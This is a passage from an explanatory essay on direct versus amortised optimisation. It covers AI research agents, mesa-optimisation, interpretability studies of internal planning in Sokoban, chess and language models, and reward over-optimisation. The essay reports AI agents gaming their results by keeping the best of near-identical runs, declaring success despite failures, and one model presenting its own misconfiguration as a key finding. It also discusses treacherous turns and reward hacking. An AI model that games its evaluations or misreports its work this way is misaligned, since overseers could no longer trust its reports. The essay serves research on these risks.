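These findings are compatible, because a model can be able to produce each step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would produce the whole solution about once in ten million tries. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the success rate on the whole solution rises to 11%. The solution is new in practice, although training only raised the probability of steps the model could already produce.

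It is also uncertain how far the gains spread. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites one study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning did, and another in which the transfer was uneven and rarer tasks needed their own training data.

### Agents that propose, test and revise

In an agent program, the model proposes a change, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next change. This is close to model-predictive control, since the agent can revise its plan after every observation. The agent chooses among whole programs or experiments, and running them provides at least part of their score.

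In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested how well this loop works in machine-learning research. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method, and compared the results with the improvement from a method that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. Fable's method achieved none of that improvement. Sol's achieved 15% when adjusted for its slower training, and this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

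Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. This is best-of-n selection among options that differ only by chance. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. In the transcripts, both models recognised the problem and continued anyway.

Newer models did not fully match the published method even when their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Besides recalling a good idea from training, the agent therefore had to implement it correctly and interpret the results well enough to keep going.

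Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw similar failures when they used six language-model agents in sequence to write research papers. Three of four attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research. Recurring problems included falling back on defaults from the training data and declaring success despite obvious failures. The first problem looks like an overly strong prior and the second like a faulty scorer. However, four attempts with older models are weak evidence.

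The scorer also caused trouble when Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the grading criteria. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

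Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models in the November round still did not meet the group's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. One could infer from this that these agents are mostly amortised and hardly search.

The finding does not establish that, because the model may have compared alternatives at length in its reasoning before producing the first attempt that graders can see. The agent may also stop early because it can't check whether a second draft of a research plan is better, whereas a wrong answer to the number puzzle is obvious. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so an agent that wrote several drafts might still not have kept the best one.

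The program around the model matters as well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similarly negative conclusion about current agents but calls its findings tentative, partly because a better program might improve the results. A more direct test would keep the model fixed and change the program, for example by requiring five drafts or adding a reliable scorer. If the extra drafts helped only with the scorer, the model would be generating adequate alternatives but the agent would lack a good way to evaluate them.

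## Search that develops inside a trained network

Engineers wrote the code that runs AlphaZero's search. Training can also produce a search that nobody wrote, which the network carries out with its own weights. Such a network is an amortised optimiser that contains a direct one, because it internally compares options and picks the one that scores best. From the outside, it looks like any other learned policy.

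*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The training algorithm is the base optimiser, and it selects networks by a base objective such as reward. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and its own objective is the mesa-objective.

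Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, and it only has to produce good results in the situations that come up in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, when every door in training is red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. Inner alignment is their term for the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the designers intended.

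The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap runs no search. Similarly, training optimised the delivery policy for speed, but the policy runs no search as it drives down the motorway.

A network can also meet only part of the definition. It looks ahead if it represents its own future steps and uses them to choose the present one. It searches if it compares several possible futures, and it has an explicit objective if it also contains a score that decides the comparison. A network can look ahead without searching, as a commuter does when picturing the next three turns of a familiar road without considering other routes.

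### Why training might favour internal search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would produce a search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the agent will face $N$ kinds of task that each need a completely different policy. Without an internal search, training has to divide its effort among them, so each task gets $P/N$ bits. Training could instead spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that adds $x$ bits to whichever task comes up. Each task then gets

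$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000, and a search that adds 10 bits per task takes 4,000 bits to build. With 100 kinds of task, each gets 100 bits without the search and 60 + 10 = 70 with it, so the search is not worth building. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 6 + 10 = 16 with it. The search is worth building once $N$ exceeds $f(x)/x$, which is 400 here.

A learned policy is worthwhile when an agent answers many similar queries, while in this model an internal search is worthwhile when the agent meets many different ones. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications, and real tasks usually have something in common.

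They also argue that a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. Listing every turn of a long maze takes a lot of information, while a general method for finding paths takes little and works on other mazes too. Training tends to favour simpler functions, so it might arrive at the general method even if it only used one maze. Memory should also help, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a calculation.

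Other pressures work against internal search. A penalty on running time favours answers that training has worked out in advance. A network also gains less from its own search if engineers have already built a tree search around it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and an incomplete search algorithm may not help the network, so training might never reach the complete version. Simple tasks don't need search. For example, a few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

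In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network could plausibly play chess well only by learning something like a tree search. Plain networks now play chess well, so researchers can test this idea by looking inside them.

### Whether a fixed-depth network can search

In a 2022 essay, Millidge gave a reason to doubt that researchers would find much search inside trained networks. A tree search repeats the same few steps many times and branches, but most networks of the time passed data through a fixed number of layers, with no loops and no built-in support for branching. Millidge tentatively concluded that powerful mesa-optimisers would be hard to fit inside such a network, but thought larger networks or new designs might change this. Millidge also noted that a search could form across several passes through the network, as in a chain of thought.

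One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. The idea that it needs loops comes from familiar algorithms that explore a graph one node at a time, but feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. If a game offers three plausible moves at each of four plies, there are 81 lines of play. An ordinary program examines these one after another, but a wide enough network might extend all of them together, one ply every layer or two. The network's depth would then limit how far ahead it can look more than how many lines it can consider. Looped transformers, which reuse their layers, would loosen that limit.

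The same reader argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that the models probably do something close to search. Another reader answered that training on that scale could supply enough heuristics, or rules of thumb, to produce the same behaviour without search. Both explanations fit what the models do, so deciding between them requires evidence from inside the network.

### Selection and control

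*Selection vs Control*, an essay by Abram Demski, argues that there are two kinds of optimisation, selection and control, and that the definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection. A selection process can try any option, measure how good it is, and try again, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer along one path using feedback from its sensors, and each turn affects the options that remain.

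A controller can contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller during a game because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Other controllers work without selection. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing options, and a plant achieves complicated results with no obvious goal stored inside it.

This contrast resembles the one between direct and amortised optimisation, but it divides systems differently. Direct and amortised optimisation are two ways of calculating an answer, whereas a controller acts in the world and cannot undo the consequences of its choices. Both delivery agents are controllers, since each drives a real van down one road at a time. Only the agent with a map also performs selection, which it does before it sets off. A hand-built thermostat is a controller that uses neither direct nor amortised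 optimisation, because it compares no options and nobody trained it.

Demski worries that a network could become a powerful controller without meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Such a network might still be severely misaligned. Demski suggests that it would be less likely to plan a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until it can safely stop, because that kind of deception seems to require explicit reasoning about the future. So evidence that a network has no internal search would be reassuring about some dangers but not all.

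### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned from 250 million moves on 8×8 boards with four boxes. The agent had a recurrent network that ran its three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick. It had no explicit model of the game and no search code.

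For Bush and colleagues, a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

They looked for plans by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The activations are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A probe could predict from those 32 numbers alone whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the network itself had done most of the computation behind these predictions. Plotted on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

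The plans also improved when the agent had more time to think. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes could first decode its plans clearly.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited its activations, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used patterns from untrained probes.

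| Edited plan | Source of the pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In some levels, the decoded plan first ran along an impossible route and then changed to a longer one that worked. In others, the agent switched which box it planned to push to which target.

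Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, which counts against the view that internal planning requires recurrence. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less structured environment. A grid game suits the network they studied unusually well because its activations already form a map.

### How the network builds a plan

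Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a network with the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers found that 59 of them store the plan. A high number for a square in a "box moves right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels hold moves the agent will make soon, and others hold moves for much later, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans getting mixed up.

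When the researchers stopped these 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because stopping a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

The network builds its plan in four overlapping stages:

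1. Start: filters detect boxes and targets and activate the first squares of possible paths beside them.
2. Extend: small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, pass the activation on to the next square, either straight ahead or round a corner. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Prune: a wall or other obstacle produces a negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge.
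4. Choose: when a box has two possible paths, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

The third stage is a form of backtracking. The fourth chooses between alternative paths, and when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this choice, both paths stayed active. They found the same kernels and the same competition in four more networks they trained separately. The original network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but they used their understanding of the algorithm to get it to solve a 40×40 level, by strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4.

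So the agent looks ahead and searches, but it is harder to decide whether it has an explicit objective. The activations in the path channels work somewhat like a score, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the path with the strongest activations. Taufeeque and colleagues call these activations a learned value function and conclude that an agentic mesa-optimiser exists.

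However, this score leaves out part of the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a short path earns more reward than a long one, but the activations don't reflect path length. The agent still usually takes the shorter path because that path is established first and suppresses the other. For example, if paths grow by two squares per tick from each end, an eight-square path joins up after two ticks and a twelve-square path after three. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

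The preference for short paths is therefore part of how the search works, not part of anything the search uses as input. Only part of the objective is "explicitly represented" in the strict sense. A more convincing test would change only the internal score and check whether the same machinery then produced plans for the new goal. Such a test would also be relevant to proposals to align an AI system by redirecting its internal search.

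The gain from extra computation is also modest. Showing the network the initial board ten times before it acts raises the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The agent solves most of the levels it can solve without this extra computation.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network is a harder test of Millidge's argument because it has 15 layers and no recurrence. It normally guides an external tree search and learned to reproduce that search's results. It could do this through an internal search or through a large collection of heuristics.

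In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's network without its external search on about 22,500 puzzles. They chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, because simple heuristics are less likely to solve them. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who sees the checkmate will play the sacrifice, so information about h4 should affect the choice of the first move.

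To check, they used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer works. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. If the network's output changes a lot, that square held information the network needed.

The square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55.

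They also found part of the route the information takes. Attention heads move information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often moves it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

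These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues state that they tested whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network weighs the two lines against each other, but also if two separate pattern detectors each add to the probability of their own move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

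Cruz also measured how far ahead the network looks, counting each player's move as one. The fifth move often mattered, and the seventh was weakly detectable, which seems close to the limit. This is consistent with a newer search-free chess network's trouble with five-move checkmates, which take nine moves by this count. The look-ahead also varies with the position. It is strongest when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and the head in layer 12 matters more when checkmate is near.

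A fixed-depth network can therefore look several plies ahead, which supports the reply to Millidge. The evidence that Leela searches is suggestive, and nobody has identified the score that such a search would use. A natural candidate is Leela's second output, the value head, which predicts the result of the game, but the network can choose a move that the value head rates below another.

### Correct moves that the final layers override

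*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles where this happens, which it calls forgotten puzzles. The study used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would play if its remaining layers were skipped. In these puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move. In all of them, the network reliably finds the rest of the winning line once someone has played the first move for it.

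They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these positions and found that look-ahead was still working. It raised the probability of the right move, but not by enough. The third move's square still had an outsized effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

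About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten moves involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for cautious play, such as guarding one's own king. They found that late layers favor cautious moves more than earlier layers do.

To test the idea, the researchers added a fixed pattern to the network's activations in one of the last layers, which made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show how the network implements that caution, and the steering experiments covered only one network.

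In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Getting these ratings requires making each move on the board and running the network again, which the network can't do within a single pass. An agent that made this comparison before each move would choose correctly in nearly all of these positions. It would be doing direct optimisation, one move deep, using the network's existing value head.

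The network was not trained to make this mistake either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these positions, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a pattern that usually works.

The layers responsible also make the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different depths, the version that stopped one layer early had a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network. Removing the last layer would restore many sacrifices but make the network a much weaker player.

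An internal algorithm need not determine behaviour, because the network adds the algorithm's result to other contributions. Suppose look-ahead correctly favours a sacrifice, and after the second-to-last layer the sacrifice has a score of 3 and a quiet move has a score of 2. If these were the only options, the network would play the sacrifice with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, based on these scores. The last layer then subtracts 2 from the sacrifice's score, because such moves usually lose, and adds 1 to the quiet move's score. The scores are now 1 and 3, and the probability of the sacrifice falls to 12%. The look-ahead still affected the output, but the network usually plays the wrong move.

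For the same reason, we can't predict what a network will do just from finding a search inside it. The network may act on the search's result in most situations and on habit in the rest. A network that gives a wrong answer may still have been able to work out the right one. Leela's external search partly makes up for this. With enough simulations, it finds the winning move in forgotten puzzles, but it takes longer because the final layer gives that move a low prior.

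### Planning inside language models

A language model can write its plans down in a chain of thought. It might also plan within its activations, where nobody can read the plan directly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning and set two conditions for it. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The same representation must also influence the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word.

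The second condition rules out many false alarms. A model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so it has not planned the sentence around the answer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a representation of a future word to have a causal effect, not just to be readable.

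Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Inside the models, the researchers found features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) for the planned noun. Switching these features off made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Making the features five times stronger helped models that had failed. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the noun features work mainly through intermediate features that prepare the article, rather than by direct association with "an".

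This is planning, but only one word ahead. Rhyming poetry tests planning over a longer span, because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with one that rhymed. The model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers changed that representation, both the rhyme and the words before it changed. The Qwen-3 models also often identified a rhyme early, but they rarely shaped the rest of the line around it.

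In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined rhyming in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. To test whether this reflected a plan, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in any other model.

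Those other models seem to use the end of the first line when they produce the rhyme, so they don't use the information at the line break. Even in Gemma, the experiment shows only that the model stores which sound to rhyme with. It could do that without choosing a word, let alone comparing several.

These results show that the tested language models look ahead a few words, and that Haiku looks ahead a whole line. This isn't enough to establish search, because a model can settle on "rabbit" without scoring other endings, and none of the results identifies an objective it would use to score them. The tested models are also much smaller or older than today's best. Planning grew with size among the Qwen-3 models, so the leading models may well plan further ahead within a single forward pass.

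## What each kind of optimisation does with a flawed objective

Engineers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so an agent usually optimises a proxy reward, an imperfect score that a computer can calculate. A reward model's rating of an essay, for example, is a proxy for the essay's quality. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. In machine learning, over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that performance on the true objective gets worse.

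Amortised optimisation may exploit a flawed objective less than direct optimisation does, since a learned policy does not search for the highest score each time it answers. Experiments that optimise the same proxy in both ways can test this.

### How choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Suppose the true values of a language model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores each answer at its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same curve. An answer can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated, so the answer that best-of-n picks tends to be both. With 100 samples, the chosen answer has an average score of 3.5 but an average true value of only 1.8.

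Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true value $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent bell curves centred on zero, an answer with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Errors of this kind make the score too high, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. The true value falls only if the proxy has a different kind of error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores as a strength, giving the answer a score of 10 when its true value is −5. Such an answer is selected whenever it appears among the samples.

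| Samples | Average true value with ordinary errors only | Chance that a flawed answer appears | Average true value with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |

A test on a few hundred random answers would probably miss the flaw, but a search over 1,000 answers usually finds it. In a more realistic example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

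Very few proxies are completely safe from this. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem does not establish how soon the harm begins, and a hackable proxy may stay useful through a lot of optimisation before that point.

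### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same proxy

Gao and colleagues set out to measure how far that is. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model. They call this score the gold reward.

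They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which tells us, in nats, how far the new distribution of answers $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If every answer the new model gives is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as before, the divergence is one nat. For best-of-n they used the formula

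$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Under both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation went on. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and their values differ between methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but getting there would take about 200 billion samples.

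Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long training run can go far past the peak. The table's values for reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, are invented to match the pattern that Gao and colleagues found.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
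|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 nats | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 nats | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 nats | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits well over the range they studied but cannot hold close to $d = 0$, because its slope is infinite there.

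Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so gold reward declined more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The large reward model is only a substitute for human judgement, however, and may make some of the same mistakes as the proxies. If so, the experiment understates the gap between a proxy and human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

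### Why equal divergence is not equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning takes many more nats of KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to do the same damage, but some of those nats have nothing to do with the reward. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence can therefore make reinforcement learning look milder than it is. Suppose a model opens its answers with one of 1,000 equally likely greetings, and training happens to make it always use the same one. That change adds $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, without making the answers better or worse, and this is more than best-of-1,400 sampling uses.

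Reinforcement learning tends to accumulate such changes because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. Best-of-n always samples from the original model and filters by score alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives about 6.2 for 1,400 samples. The formula is nearly exact when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. For 1,400 samples, that probability must be far below one in two million, which is usually true for long essays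 but not for one-word answers.

Comparing the two methods by proxy score is fairer, because both try to raise that score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a somewhat larger gap between the two scores and then reached a higher peak gold reward.

An earlier experiment with human judges is consistent with this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, at the same average reward, people found summaries from the two methods similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

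These results count against the idea that amortised optimisation is inherently milder than direct optimisation. A policy trained on a flawed score exploits the flaws about as much as a search that reaches the same score, and it can do so without representing or pursuing the reward. The practical difference is that an operator can correct a search at once by changing its objective, but has to retrain a policy or restore an earlier version.

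### How training adds problems of its own

A policy trained without a separate reward model can still over-optimise. Direct alignment methods train a language model on a fixed set of human preferences by making the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of these methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the limits on this movement were loose, the largest models were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data.

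The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a curve of the best-of-n type. The curve's shape is therefore weak evidence about which kind of optimisation produced it.

Training can also stall on errors that a large enough search would ignore. Suppose a model's answers have an average proxy score of 3, the best possible answer scores 9, and a bad answer scores 5. If best-of-n samples both the best answer and the bad one, it picks the best. A policy-gradient method makes every above-average answer more probable, including the bad one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the policy can then keep favouring the bad answer for a while, which slows the rise in true reward. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly may therefore be good enough for best-of-n but still work poorly for training a policy.

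A common remedy during training is to reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. This assumes that distance from the original model is a good guide to exploitation, and the greetings example shows why it may not be. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, although they suspected this depended on their settings.

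Another remedy is to collect fresh human judgements on the new model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, if the coefficients stayed the same in every round. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, but going from three to four would add only $0.29\,\beta d$.

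In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later ran four such rounds on a small language model, again using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Most versions of the procedure gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them. Keeping the judgements from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

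Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The new reward model could detect the old mistakes, but the policy had already learned them. The remedy also depends on someone judging each new batch of answers correctly, which gets harder if the policy has learned to produce answers that only look good.

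### When more samples must do harm

One advantage of search is that an operator can stop it at any time, and so limit over-optimisation if they know where to stop. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, if the true reward is bounded, its average must follow one of four patterns as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

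Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not imply that quality declines for every proxy. As $n$ grows, best-of-n concentrates on the answers the proxy scores highest. If those answers are worse than the average result for some smaller $n$, quality must eventually fall. In the example with the rare flaw, the highest-scoring answer is worth −5, so decline is certain, and quality peaks at a little over 40 samples.

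An operator who sees only proxy scores will not notice this. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the best-of-$n$ winner scores higher on the proxy than a fresh answer with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 99% for 99 samples, however bad the proxy is. But the shortfall in true reward can grow roughly with the square root of $n$.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose hedging, which means using the proxy less aggressively. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It can tune $n$ or the parameter $\lambda$ in soft best-of-n, which picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

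Hedging can remove much of the benefit of selection. Suppose a flawed answer turns up among 100 samples in the earlier example. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 cuts its chance of selection from 100% to about 7%, but it also cuts the average true value of the other selected answers from 1.8 to about 0.2. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that ordinary best-of-n is preferable when the proxy is perfect, and that an intermediate setting is best when it is not.

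In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. Tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in that test once there were about 50 samples. The method assumes that true scores are available for calibration and that later questions resemble the calibration set. They suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge to provide those scores, so any errors in its scores carry over to the tuning.

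### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A different approach is to lower the score of any answer that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from each answer's score.

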